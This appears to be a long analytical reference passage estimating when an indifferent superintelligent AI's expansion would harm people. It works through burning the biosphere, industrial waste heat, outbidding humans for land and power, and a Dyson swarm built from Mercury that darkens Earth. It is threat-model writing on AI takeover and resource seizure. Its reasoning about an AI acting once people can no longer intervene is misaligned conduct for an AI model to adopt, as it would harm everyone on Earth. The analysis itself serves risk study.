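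### Whether the biosphere is worth burning

Burning all living things would release about as much energy as land receives from eight days of sunlight, close to the ten days that Soares remembered. That is 1.3 × 10⁸ joules per square meter of land, compared with 1.7 × 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. The estimate assumes two tonnes of dry matter for each tonne of carbon, as *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes* does for plants. *The Woody Planet* reports that forests store close to 80 percent of all biomass. If forests cover 40 million square kilometers, a square meter of forest holds about as much energy as three weeks of sunlight, compared with about two days for other land.

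The biosphere's value as fuel depends on the size of the AI's industry. The next table, calculated for this reference, shows how long the whole biosphere would last if the AI used all the heat from burning it.

| Power the AI uses | The biosphere lasts |
|---|---|
| 20 terawatts, about what humanity uses | 31 years |
| 1,000 terawatts | 7.5 months |
| all the sunlight that Earth catches | 31 hours |
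| the Sun's whole output | 50 microseconds |

Burning the biosphere would add very little to the energy supply of an AI with a full set of collectors around the Sun. The biosphere could be valuable fuel for an AI just starting out, but that AI would also have the fewest machines for harvesting it. People cut roughly 2 billion tonnes of wood a year (dry weight), and at that rate harvesting the whole biosphere would take more than five centuries. Fossil fuels would be easier to take. *Do Bio-Ethanol and Synthetic Ethanol* lists 607 billion tonnes of carbon in coal and 167 billion each in oil and natural gas. Together they hold considerably more carbon than all living things, in concentrated deposits where people have already dug many of the mines and wells.

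Soares argues that the extra energy could still matter because it could speed up the AI's thinking or the design of its space probes. The universe is expanding, so probes that leave sooner can reach galaxies that later probes could not. In the same discussion, Christiano calls the speedup from burning the biosphere "a rounding error" compared with the time an AI would lose by keeping the Earth livable. Christiano seems right, though a completely indifferent AI would still have reason to take a small gain.

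An AI would have a stronger motive to clear a forest for the land than for the wood. Suppose a power station turns 40 percent of the heat from burning biomass into electricity, and a solar panel turns 20 percent of sunlight into electricity. A panel on an average square meter of land then produces as much electricity in about two weeks as burning everything that grew there, and it keeps producing for decades. Burning the whole biosphere would also harm any survivors, because it would release 550 billion tonnes of carbon into an atmosphere that, according to the same list, holds 750 billion.

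Living things are almost irrelevant as a source of material. Carbonate rocks such as limestone contain about 3 million times as much carbon as the biosphere and 30 billion times as much as all human bodies, so an AI would have little reason to pursue people for their atoms when it could quarry rock. An AI in a hurry might still prefer biomass, because extracting carbon from limestone takes energy, whereas burning biomass releases energy.

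### The case for starting in space

Sunlight is stronger and steadier in space than on the ground. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that a panel in the right orbit can receive up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at a middle latitude on Earth. Forethought finds a factor of three to five when comparing orbit with a good site on the ground, such as a desert. Panels in space also need no glass to protect them from hail, and an AI that relied on them would not have to store energy for the night.

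Lifting material off the Moon or an asteroid takes a small fraction of the energy needed on Earth. An industry there would have no forests, weather or oceans to work around, and it could grow for a long time before running short of room. Heat is less of a problem than rough first estimates suggest. A machine in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it, which by those estimates would take impractically large panels, but Forethought's closer analysis found that radiators could make up 2 to 5 percent of the total cost of an orbital data center. Nobody has yet flown radiators as light as that analysis requires.

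An AI can't choose freely where to put its first factory, because that factory will be wherever people have already built it. If it could, these advantages might well decide the location.

### What computing in orbit costs now

Until recently, there was little evidence about when moving industry off the Earth makes economic sense. There is now some, because several companies are trying to put AI data centers in space.

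On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission licensed SpaceX to operate up to a million data center satellites, according to *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers* (Riley, 2026). SpaceX must have at least one operating by November 2033 and all million by 2040. It had described the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (quoted in FCC, 2026). Such a civilization can use the whole output of its star. At 100 kilowatts each, a million satellites would use 100 gigawatts, which is half a percent of the power humanity uses now and about one part in 4 million billion of the Sun's output (calculated for this reference).

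Google is moving more slowly. Its prototype satellite reached orbit on October 1 (Beals, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, 2026). Google plans a larger test for early 2029, with each satellite about as powerful as one rack in a data center (EconoTimes, *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch*, 2026).

None of this is cheap yet. The consultancy BCG estimates that a data center in orbit would cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as one on the ground today, and expects orbit to struggle to compete even after realistic improvements. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, compared four independent cost models and found a range from about one and a half to more than three times the cost on the ground. Canales expects SpaceX to get no further than a pilot fleet. (He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that asked the FCC to refuse the license, but BCG's figure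 falls within the same range.)

Forethought is more optimistic because it looks ahead to cheaper rockets. In its model, one gigawatt of computing on the ground, connected to the grid, costs $37.6 billion over five years. The same gigawatt in orbit costs $48.2 billion if launch costs $250 a kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100, and $30.3 billion at $50. The two cheaper cases also assume lighter hardware. Ground and orbit would cost about the same at around $100 a kilogram, which requires each Starship to fly about ten times. When Forethought published the estimate in May, SpaceX had not yet recovered Starship's upper stage for reuse. In November it caught one returning from orbit for the first time (Jewett 2026, *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time*).

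The number of launches is a tighter limit than the price. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared. Forethought estimates that these would put about half a gigawatt of computing into orbit each year. Musk's rule of thumb, 100 kilowatts per tonne of satellite, would make it about 3 gigawatts if each rocket carried 200 tonnes. That rule looks generous, because van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, lists the next Starlink communications satellite at 100 kilowatts for 2 tonnes, which is half as much power per tonne even without the added mass of computer racks.

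Van Berkel also finds that training a large model in orbit is harder than answering users' questions there. One satellite can answer a question by itself, but training requires thousands of machines to combine their results at every step. In van Berkel's model, 8,000 satellites pass data to their neighbors by laser, and the total traffic that can cross from one half of the fleet to the other is thousands of times smaller than for 8,000 densely cabled racks on the ground. Training then costs at least 100 times as much, though van Berkel calls this only a rough indication, and it depends on the lasers in use today. Google's researchers think links a hundred times faster are possible if satellites fly a few hundred meters apart, and they have reached 800 gigabits per second in one direction in the laboratory.

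### The case for starting on Earth

A superintelligence would not face the same prices as SpaceX, and it could avoid many of the delays that make orbit attractive to companies, such as waiting up to five years for a grid connection or fighting local opposition to a new building. Forethought notes that orbit may soon be the fastest place to build, partly because companies there deal with so few authorities. An AI that people can no longer stop wouldn't have to deal with authorities on the ground either. It would lack one of the companies' main reasons for moving to orbit, so it would move there later than their example suggests.

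Estimates based on present technology also overstate the difficulty of computing in space in other ways. Forethought assumes that chips that fail in orbit stay broken, so a satellite fleet would lose 38 percent of its computing power in five years. An AI with capable robots could repair its satellites. It could also join its machines into one large structure instead of connecting thousands of small satellites by laser.

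The most important evidence in Forethought's model is probably the cost of computers, which is the same in all six of its scenarios, three on the ground and three in orbit. At $25.6 billion per gigawatt, computers make up more than half the total cost, and they are all made in factories on Earth. The rockets, propellant and solar panels come from Earth too. At this stage, moving data centers into space would save some land and electricity on the ground, but it would still require more mines, chip plants and rocket factories on Earth. An AI would need Earth until it could make computers and machine tools from lunar or asteroid rock. Chip plants are among the most complicated factories people have built, and they rely on thousands of suppliers, so even a superintelligence would probably expand on Earth before it could copy them elsewhere.

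Everything it launched would also pass through Earth's atmosphere, and many satellites would pass through again when they fell back. Van Berkel cites simulations by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites burn up every year, and the resulting aluminum oxide changes temperatures in the upper atmosphere by about 1.5 degrees. Musk has said he wants to launch at least a million tonnes a year. If the satellites wore out after five years and burned up as fast as new ones were launched, the amount burning up each year would be at least a hundred times the amount in the simulations.

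Earth therefore belongs in the order twice. Its surface, where people live and where the factories, mines, ports and power lines are, comes at the beginning, and its deep rock comes much later, after the Moon, the asteroids and probably Mercury. Mercury is far easier to dismantle than Earth, which is a reason to leave Earth's deep rock until later, but this has little bearing on when industry would need the land that people use.

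### A low rank is only a delay

Soares's remark that the AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere applies to every row of the table. A ranking shows only the order in which an AI takes resources, but people often misread it as showing which ones the AI leaves alone.

The ranking matters while the AI is short of something it needs for the work. Suppose a crew of mining robots returns 10 units on Mercury and 6 on Earth, and the AI has 1,000 crews. It sends all of them to Mercury. But if building another crew takes only 2 units, the AI will keep building them. Once Mercury has no room for more, the next crew goes to Earth, even though Mercury is the better site, because the crew still returns more than it took to build.

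The first theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly requires that a project in the human region use only resources the AI's other plans leave idle. A project that would take robots away from better work fails this condition, so Earth might have to wait, but only until the robots have nothing better to do.

The wait could be shorter than the table suggests. Suppose that the total mass an AI has used doubles at regular intervals and that it leaves Earth's deep rock until everything else is gone. Going from all of Mercury to all the other rocky bodies takes about four doublings. Going on to use up Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune as well, with nearly 450 times the mass of Earth, takes about nine more. If the doubling time were one year, Earth's place at the back of the line would therefore be worth 13 years, and if it were ten years, 130. (These figures, calculated for this reference,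 take steady doubling for granted, and lifting gas out of Jupiter could slow it a great deal.)

An AI can build a machine to collect even a small resource, and doing so is worthwhile if the machine yields resources worth more than those it uses. A common objection is that people don't stop to pick up every penny, but that is because they have better uses for their time and can't build another person to go back for the penny.

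Earth's rock could probably be used to generate more energy than lifting it off the planet takes. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes 63 megajoules. If that kilogram became a square meter of solar collector with an efficiency of 20 percent, it would generate that much energy in less than three days at Earth's distance from the Sun. Manufacturing the collector would take additional energy, perhaps much more, but so would making one from Mercury's rock.

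An AI could still leave Earth alone permanently. It might want so little that it never gets that far down the list, or it might find the planet more useful intact, for research, for example. It might also care, however slightly, about what lives there. These reasons all depend on what the AI wants, and none of them follows from Earth's small share of the solar system.

### The Sun as material

The Sun is the last and largest item on the list. It is a store of matter as well as a source of light, and Soares allows that an AI might rip it apart instead of surrounding it with collectors. About 1.4 percent of the Sun's mass is elements heavier than helium, which amounts to more than 4,000 times the mass of the Earth, or about ten times the mass of all the planets together.

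Lifting a kilogram of material from the Sun's surface takes 190,000 megajoules, about 3,000 times as much as from Earth's. Even if the AI used the Sun's entire output, removing one Earth's mass of gas would take about 93 years. Nearly all of that gas would be hydrogen and helium, so an AI that mainly wanted iron would dismantle every planet before mining the Sun.

Fusing the hydrogen could, however, supply the energy needed to remove it. Fusing a kilogram into helium releases about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ joules, enough to lift 3,300 kilograms from the Sun's surface. An AI with reactors that could use this energy efficiently would not be limited to sunlight, and it could mine faster by building more reactors. The work might then take far less than the 19 million years in the table, but no one knows how much less because no one has designed the equipment.

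A very patient AI would have reason to mine the Sun to conserve its hydrogen, as well as to get building materials. The Sun fuses about 600 million tonnes of hydrogen a second, and most of the energy is lost to space. A smaller star burns much more slowly. SC2_Alexandros (2025) argues in a LessWrong post that an AI planning billions of years ahead would almost certainly remove some of the Sun's mass to save fuel, though the forum's moderators judged the post to be below their standard for new authors. The post uses the rule that a star's brightness rises with the 3.5th power of its mass, so a Sun with half the mass would be about an eleventh as bright and last nearly six times as long. The post gives this rule for stars at least twice as heavy as the Sun, but a similar one holds for stars like ours.

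The post's claim that an AI would "almost certainly" remove mass from the Sun is much harder to accept than the idea of removing mass from a star, which the post traces to work by Criswell in 1985. An AI with collectors all around the Sun would already be catching the energy that now goes to waste, and might prefer to spend it early. It would also have very little reason to hurry. The Sun burns only about one part in 100,000 of its mass in a million years, so an AI that cared only about saving fuel could wait longer than humans have existed and lose almost nothing.

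People on Earth would probably die before an AI could remove half the Sun's mass. Losing that much mass would dim the Sun enough to freeze Earth, but long before then, the AI would need so much machinery around the Sun that it could block the light.

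## Estimate when industry on Earth would crowd out or overheat people

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power. Industry would have to double that 44 times to use the Sun's whole output, but if it stayed on Earth, about nine doublings would be enough to warm the surface by 6 degrees Celsius. The planet would become dangerous with four-fifths of the doublings still to come, so a forecast based on when the solar system runs short of resources would put the date of harm much too late. This is probably the best reason to agree with Christiano that damage from rapid industrialization matters more than a Dyson swarm.

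### The heat balance

Almost all the energy industry uses ends up as heat, whether it melts steel or runs a chip. Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it must get warmer to radiate more. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) modeled how this waste heat would affect a planet like ours if its inhabitants kept using more energy. They were mainly interested in how long alien civilizations might last, but the model applies equally well to an AI's factories.

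On average, each square meter of Earth absorbs S(1 − A)/4 watts of sunlight. S is the strength of sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun, 1,360 watts per square meter, and A is the share that clouds, ice and ground reflect, about 0.3. We divide by 4 because Earth catches light like a disc but spreads it over a sphere with four times the disc's area. The result is 238 watts. A surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴, where σ is a physical constant, and the greenhouse effect in effect lets only a fraction τ of that escape. If industry adds Q watts of heat per square meter, then in the long run:

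S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

Without industry, T is T₀, about 288 kelvin or 15 degrees Celsius. If we divide the equation with industry by the one without it, σ and τ drop out, which leaves the warming ΔT:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A)))^¼ − 1]

At present Q is 0.04 watts per square meter, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added, so waste heat contributes almost nothing to today's warming. If waste heat grew to 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or 3.4 watts per square meter, the formula gives a warming of 1.0 degree. For 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, it gives 0.7 degrees. Waste heat equal to all the absorbed sunlight would warm the surface by 54 degrees.

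These figures are too low, as Balbi and Lingam acknowledge, because the model holds the atmosphere fixed. Warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts per square meter, which climate scientists expect to eventually warm the surface by about 3 degrees, while the formula would give 1.2 degrees. If waste heat sets off the same feedbacks, the true warming is about two and a half times what the formula gives, at least while the warming is moderate.

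Balbi and Lingam use two danger levels for warming. The lower one is 6 degrees, which was enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity in simulations of how extinctions spread among species that depend on each other. The higher one is 42 degrees, at which a planet like Earth could begin to lose its water to space. They also note that at 12 degrees, large parts of the Earth might be too hot for humans and most other mammals. One more doubling of waste heat would raise the warming from 6 degrees to 12.

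Balbi and Lingam find that a planet becomes uninhabitable in less than 1,000 years if its energy use grows by about 1 percent a year. They count from around 1800 rather than from today. From today's energy use, growth of 1 percent a year would reach the 6-degree level in about 630 years, and growth of 2 percent in about 320 (calculated for this report from their formula). Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, similarly puts the thermodynamic limit to economic growth less than 400 years away.

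### From doublings to dates

We turn a level of power into a date by counting the doublings needed to reach it from today's 20 terawatts and multiplying by the doubling time. We calculated the table below with Balbi and Lingam's formula, assuming that growth stays on Earth until the last row and that all the energy comes from fuel.

| Level reached | Power, terawatts | Doublings | If doubling takes 30 years | 1 year | 1 month |
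|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of incoming sunlight (1 degree) | 1,700 | 6.4 | 190 years | 6.4 years | 6 months |
| 6 degrees of warming | 10,400 | 9.0 | 270 years | 9 years | 9 months |
| 42 degrees of warming | 88,000 | 12.1 | 360 years | 12 years | 12 months |
| All absorbed sunlight (54 degrees) | 121,000 | 12.6 | 380 years | 13 years | 13 months |
| The Sun's whole output | 390 trillion | 44.1 | 1,300 years | 44 years | 3.7 years |

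The 30-year column is close to past growth. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) reports that the world's energy use grew by 2.1 percent a year between 1964 and 2024, doubling about every 32 years.

The dates depend little on the physics. With the water-vapor and ice feedbacks included, 6 degrees of warming would take about 4,000 terawatts instead of 10,400, which brings the date forward by less than one and a half doublings. Even if the AI learned to do everything with a tenth of the energy, the date would come only 3.3 doublings later. But if we get the doubling time wrong by a factor of ten, our estimate of the time remaining is also wrong by a factor of ten, so estimators should spend most of their effort on the growth rate.

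The formula gives the temperature at which Earth would settle, but the oceans take time to warm up, so warming would lag behind the formula if industry grew very fast. If industry has to heat the top 70 meters of the ocean too, the 6 degrees arrive after about ten years instead of nine when power doubles every year, and after 13 months instead of nine when it doubles every month (calculated for this reference). Land would heat up sooner than the water, so people living far from the coast would get less of this delay.

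### How fast industry could grow

Today's economy can't double every year because it can't manufacture workers, and more factories would be of little use without workers to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) asks what would happen if AIs and robots could do all the work, including building more robots.

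Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* calculates the fastest rate at which an economy could grow by reinvesting everything it makes. It calls this the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who first worked out how to find it. The calculation combines the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out. The economy would double roughly every year, or in somewhat under two years with construction delays. Reinvesting only half the output would still double it every 20 months. An economy that avoided fossil fuels and ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would double about every two years, because that equipment is more expensive at today's production costs.

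Binder assumes no new inventions, so this is a cautious estimate for a superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) get similar numbers from a different calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They imagine automated factories that take two years to build as many factories again. If three-quarters of them work on building more, the total doubles about every two and a half years. They also estimate that a $100,000 robot doing the work of several employees who each earn $50,000 a year could pay for itself in less than six months.

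MacAskill and Moorhouse use biological examples to estimate the peak growth rate. Fruit flies can double their mass in less than a week, and duckweed in less than two days. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* also finds it plausible that physical infrastructure could eventually double in weeks. Fruit flies seem a weak precedent to me because they eat ready-made food, while industry has to smelt ore. Duckweed is a better one, since it builds itself from water, air, light and dissolved minerals.

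A solar panel now takes roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it. At that rate, industry running only on solar panels would need at least about eight months to double its power, even if it used all its energy to make more panels. To double every month, it would need panels that generated that much energy in six weeks. We can't rule this out for a superintelligence, but the one-month column in the table depends on machines that nobody knows how to make. The one-year column is roughly how fast American industry could grow without its labor shortage.

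Growth would also start slowly, because hardly any automated industry exists yet. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, Binder models an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and receives new equipment from the ordinary economy each year. If the sector grows at rate g and the ordinary economy adds I a year, its size after t years is (I/g)(e^(gt) − 1). For an example calculated for this report, suppose each year's new equipment can use 0.4 terawatts, or 2 percent of humanity's present consumption. With a doubling time of one year, the automated sector passes today's total energy use after about five years and reaches the 6-degree level after 14. With a doubling time of two years, it reaches that level after 26 years. The amount of equipment added each year has little effect on these dates, since cutting it to a tenth would add only 3.3 doublings.

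Electricity might delay industrial growth for longer, because generating it takes a lot of equipment. In Binder's model of the transition, supply takes about four years to double, then another two to double again. Copper could run short too. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a very large solar expansion would need 20 billion tonnes of it, about three times all known and suspected deposits. Ordinary rock contains thousands of times more, but at concentrations too low to be worth mining today.

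Some economists expect much slower growth. Jones and Tonetti model an economy with "weak links", tasks that people still have to do and that limit how much the whole economy can produce, even when machines do the rest. In their results, which they call very preliminary, automation raises output by only 4 percent by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060. Binder replies that even if one task in 20 still needed people, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

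The reply is good, but if energy use grows in proportion to output, a 20-fold expansion takes us only to 400 terawatts. That is below every level in the table, so a single task in 20 that machines could not do would be enough to prevent serious overheating until they could do it. I doubt that any task would hold back the AI in question here for long, because a superintelligence should be able to build a machine for the last task and would have four doublings of output in which to do so.

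Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about this work in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible, but that the analyses "say very little about its likelihood". That seems fair, but some of the uncertainty is about whether governments would allow such an explosion, and that uncertainty disappears once people can no longer intervene.

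### Panels take land, reactors add heat

The table assumes that all the heat is new to the planet. This is true of fission, fusion and fossil fuels, which release energy that would otherwise stay in the fuel. A typical nuclear plant turns a third of its heat into electricity, so every watt of electricity puts three watts of heat into the environment, two at the plant and one wherever someone uses the power.

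Solar panels mostly redirect sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's model, they add heat only because they are darker than what they cover. A perfectly black, perfectly efficient panel would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of power, but real panels add more. A panel that turns 20 percent of the light into electricity, reflects 5 percent, and covers ground that reflected 20 percent would add 0.75 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, a quarter as much as the nuclear plant. On pale desert sand that reflects 40 percent, the same panel would add 1.75 watts (both calculated for this reference).

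Solar power would affect people mainly by taking up space. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that humanity could use 100 times as much energy by capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts, but this would require panels that convert all the light. At 20 percent efficiency and an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square meter, a hundredfold increase would take 50 million square kilometers. That is a seventh of the oceans, a third of all land, or slightly more than all cropland and pasture.

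An AI would presumably fill the deserts with solar panels first. The world has about 28 million square kilometers of desert and other barren land, enough for roughly 1,100 terawatts, and industry would reach that level after about six doublings. Further panels would have to go on farmland, in place of forests or out to sea. The physicist Tom Murphy calculates on his blog Do the Math that covering all land with panels that are 20 percent efficient would yield about 7,000 terawatts. Industry would reach that level between eight and nine doublings from now, so an AI using solar power on land would run out of space slightly before one using reactors warmed the planet by 6 degrees.

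If the AI switched to fusion to save space, it would reach the heat limit before it ran out of fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the heavy hydrogen in the oceans, the fuel for one kind of fusion, would last about 147 years even if energy use grew by 15 percent a year. At that growth rate, they expect waste heat to bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years.

Burning fossil fuels would cause harm earliest. People now release about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year this way. If that amount doubled every year, it would take less than six years to release another 750 billion tonnes, about as much as the atmosphere already holds (calculated for this reference). There would be enough fuel for this, since Binder expects only oil to run short, and Nachtrieb and Smith put the world's coal resources at about 21 trillion tonnes. Even a superintelligence might start with fossil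 fuels, because the power stations that burn them already exist.

### Outbidding

People could lose access to electricity or food while deserts are still empty and waste heat is still trivial, because automated industry would compete with them for things whose supply can't grow quickly. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers in the early years, and expects physical goods to get more expensive, even though machines will eventually make them very cheap. For a while, more people might work in factories than do now.

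So far, machines take a small share of the world's electricity. Nachtrieb and Smith put AI at 1.5 percent in 2024, though the data they use appear to cover data centers of every kind. The share is rising, because demand from data centers has grown by about 15 percent a year for the last five years and other demand by about 3 percent. They expect it to equal all other electricity use by around 2050. (Their own growth rates give a date in the later 2050s.)

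Nachtrieb and Smith also suggest that higher electricity prices would slow the growth of AI by making it less profitable. This protects people only if electricity becomes too expensive for running machines before it becomes too expensive for households. One of Binder's examples is a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. If the robot draws 1 kilowatt, its owner could pay $3 per kilowatt-hour, around ten times what households pay even in expensive countries, and still spend only a tenth of what the robot earns. Few households could pay that for long. The robot's owner couldn't either once there were enough robots to lower the price of labor, but workers would then be earning less too.

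Whether wages would fall overall is an open question. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviewed economists' models of full automation and found that growth speeds up dramatically while workers' share of income plummets. Total wages depend on both. If output grew 100-fold and the workers' share fell from 60 percent to 0.3 percent, total wages would halve. If the share fell only to 3 percent, they would rise fivefold. According to Trammell and Korinek, the outcome depends partly on how much production relies on natural resources, since building more machines doesn't create more land.

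Competition for land could make food much more expensive. The world has about 2,000 square meters of cropland for each person. Covered with 20-percent-efficient solar panels, that much land would supply 80 kilowatts on average, and at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour the electricity would sell for about $35,000 a year (calculated for this reference, before the cost of the panels). Nobody would grow wheat on the land if they could get more for it from a solar company. This doesn't happen now because panels cost far more than the land beneath them and there is plenty of desert. It would start to happen when panels were cheap and the good desert sites were full, at around 1,000 terawatts. People who owned farmland would become very rich if someone still enforced their property rights, and everyone else would have to buy food at prices that matched what the land could earn by powering machines.

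People could be outbid before an AI takes over, so this first threshold may come earlier than the starting date of the other estimates. Governments might then still be able to tax the machines or ration electricity, but Binder worries that they would have less reason to act. A state that gets its income and soldiers from machines no longer depends on its citizens, much as rulers with oil wells can ignore theirs.

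### Where such estimates go wrong

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the oceans would boil in 67 years. Their arithmetic is correct, but the date is hard to believe because they take a growth rate of 15 percent a year, which describes data centers, and apply it to all the energy humanity uses. Data centers use about 0.05 terawatts, compared with 20 for humanity as a whole. If only data centers grow at 15 percent, they take 40 years to reach 20 terawatts, and the oceans boil in about 107 years instead of 67 (calculated for this reference). Nachtrieb and Smith do separate the two kinds of demand in another simulation, but people are likely to quote the number from the simpler version.

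Their formula also has no greenhouse effect in it, so their Earth starts at 18 degrees below zero and has extra room to warm up. Oddly, this matters much less. It doubles the power needed to reach the boiling point, but at 15 percent growth a doubling takes less than five years. (The boiling point is also a strange place to put the limit, since nearly everyone would have died long before.)

Growth rates measured on something small and new are especially unreliable. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months, and 570,000 robotic arms, with production doubling every eight years. Extending both trends for ten years gives 17 billion humanoids and 1.4 million arms a year. Epoch AI calls the base for humanoids tiny and anomalous.

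*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) predicts that heat from human activity will breach critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years, and proposes AI's heat as a new "planetary boundary", or safe limit on how far people can disturb the Earth. However, it gets that figure by projecting Earth's whole energy imbalance, the difference between what the planet absorbs and what it radiates. This imbalance, about 1 watt per square meter, is a serious danger, but greenhouse gases cause nearly all of it. All the world's data centers produce about a ten-thousandth as much heat, so the projection would be almost the same without them.

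All the dates in the table also assume that growth stays on Earth. An AI that could make chips and machine tools from lunar rock could also expand off Earth. At a doubling time of one year, it would have about nine years to develop that ability before reaching the 6-degree level. But moving some industry into space wouldn't cool the Earth. To keep the planet livable, the AI would have to stop expanding on the ground while further growth there was still useful to it. An indifferent AI would do this only if the same machines were worth more elsewhere or the heat had begun to damage its own equipment.

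The superintelligence might also cool the planet with reflective particles in the air or sunshades in space, both of which Balbi and Lingam mention. To cancel the heat from 10,400 terawatts of industry, a shade would have to remove 8.6 percent of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Plants use less than half of the energy in sunlight, so a shade that blocked mainly infrared could perhaps remove half of the absorbed sunlight and still let crops grow. Industry could then reach about 60,000 terawatts without warming the surface, which would delay 6 degrees of warming until industry had doubled two or three more times. At 121,000 terawatts, the shade would have to block all the sunlight that Earth absorbs.

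But the AI would have to want the Earth cool, and machines tolerate heat far better than people do. An engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_C/T_H of its heat into work, where T_H is the temperature of its heat source and T_C that of its surroundings, both in kelvin. For a power station with a source at 600 kelvin, warming the surroundings by 42 degrees lowers this limit from 52 percent to 45 percent. An AI might well build a sunshade to avoid losing that electricity, or it might build another power station instead.

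## Estimate when collectors around the Sun would darken or heat the Earth

Collectors around the Sun would take much longer to harm people than factories on the ground. Industry on Earth would warm the planet by 6 degrees after about nine doublings from today's level. A swarm that starts as one square kilometer of panels on Mercury would need about 48 doublings to block 1 percent of Earth's sunlight. But an AI might move its industry off the Earth early, or cool the planet for its own machines, and then the date when people are harmed would depend on the swarm.

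### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for building such a swarm comes from *Eternity in six hours*, a paper about aliens. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked how hard it would be to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. To power the launches, which need an enormous amount of energy, they worked out how to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm.

The plan is a loop. Panels power machines that dig up Mercury and throw the material into space, where it becomes collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, and the digging speeds up. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the following:

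- The first panels cover 1 square kilometer of Mercury's surface.
- Collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch.
- A tenth of the delivered energy lifts material, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into breaking up and reprocessing rock, or is lost.
- Half of the planet is suitable for collectors. Spread over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, that half comes to 3.92 kilograms per square meter, the weight of an iron sheet half a millimeter thick.
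- It takes five years to turn a load of material into collectors and move them into place.

On these assumptions Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of it goes in the last four years.

A rough calculation made for this reference shows why. Sunlight at Mercury's distance is about 9,000 watts per square meter, so a square meter of collector delivers 3,000 watts. Producing another square meter takes about 700 megajoules, which the first one delivers in less than three days. Almost all the delay comes from the five years of processing and placement. During those years the first panels lift enough material for nearly 700 square kilometers of collectors, and when these start work they do the same on a larger scale. The swarm soon settles into growing about 140-fold every five years, which means it doubles roughly every eight months. At that pace about 98 percent of the planet leaves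 in the last four years. (Working forward from the same inputs, we get 35 years instead of 31. The difference is too small to matter here.)

Armstrong and Sandberg remark that the details are "not all that important" as long as the loop works. This is fair for their purpose, since a few centuries either way make no difference to an alien civilization that has had a billion years. The details matter more for estimating when collectors would darken or heat the Earth.

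*Eternity in Six Hours* estimates that launching probes with 30-gram payloads to every reachable galaxy would take at most six hours of the complete swarm's output. An AI that wanted nothing else could then turn its collectors edge-on to the Sun, restoring sunlight to Earth after less than a night of darkness. With 500-tonne payloads, the slowest version of the plan would take 11,400 years.

### When the daylight goes

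The 31 years is the time needed to dismantle Mercury, though people often quote it as the time to build the swarm. Each collector takes five years to reach its place, so when the last rock leaves the planet, only collectors whose material left before year 26 are working. They cover less than 1 percent of the sphere. The table, calculated for this reference, combines the published date with the growth we worked out above. It assumes that collectors never overlap and that nobody leaves a gap for Earth.

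| Year | Daylight lost on Earth | Cooling, if no heat comes back from the collectors |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.004 percent | none that anyone could measure |
| 31 (Mercury gone) | 0.5 percent | 0.4 degrees |
| 32 | 1 percent | 0.9 degrees |
| 33 | 3 percent | 2 degrees |
| 34 | 8 percent | 6 degrees |
| 35 | 22 percent | 17 degrees |
| 36 | all of it | far below freezing, over years |

Physics Today's *Lowering Earth's temperature with a dust shield* reports a calculation by Benjamin Bromley and colleagues that blocking 1.8 percent of sunlight would significantly cool the planet. The swarm passes that level in year 32 or 33. For the first three decades, people looking at the sky with the naked eye would see nothing wrong, though they could see Mercury disappearing through a telescope.

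The change looks largest in the last year because the remaining planet has less gravity, so the same energy lifts more of it. If the collectors were scattered at random and some shaded others, a total collector area equal to the sphere's would block only 63 percent of the light, so full darkness would need more collectors.

Growing from one square kilometer to a full sphere takes 55 doublings. That is 55 years if the collectors' area doubles every year, 14 years if it doubles every three months, and under five years if it doubles every month. The warning time shrinks in proportion. Going from 1 percent of daylight lost to all of it takes less than seven doublings, or less than seven months if the area doubles monthly. As with factories on Earth, starting with a larger area saves little time.

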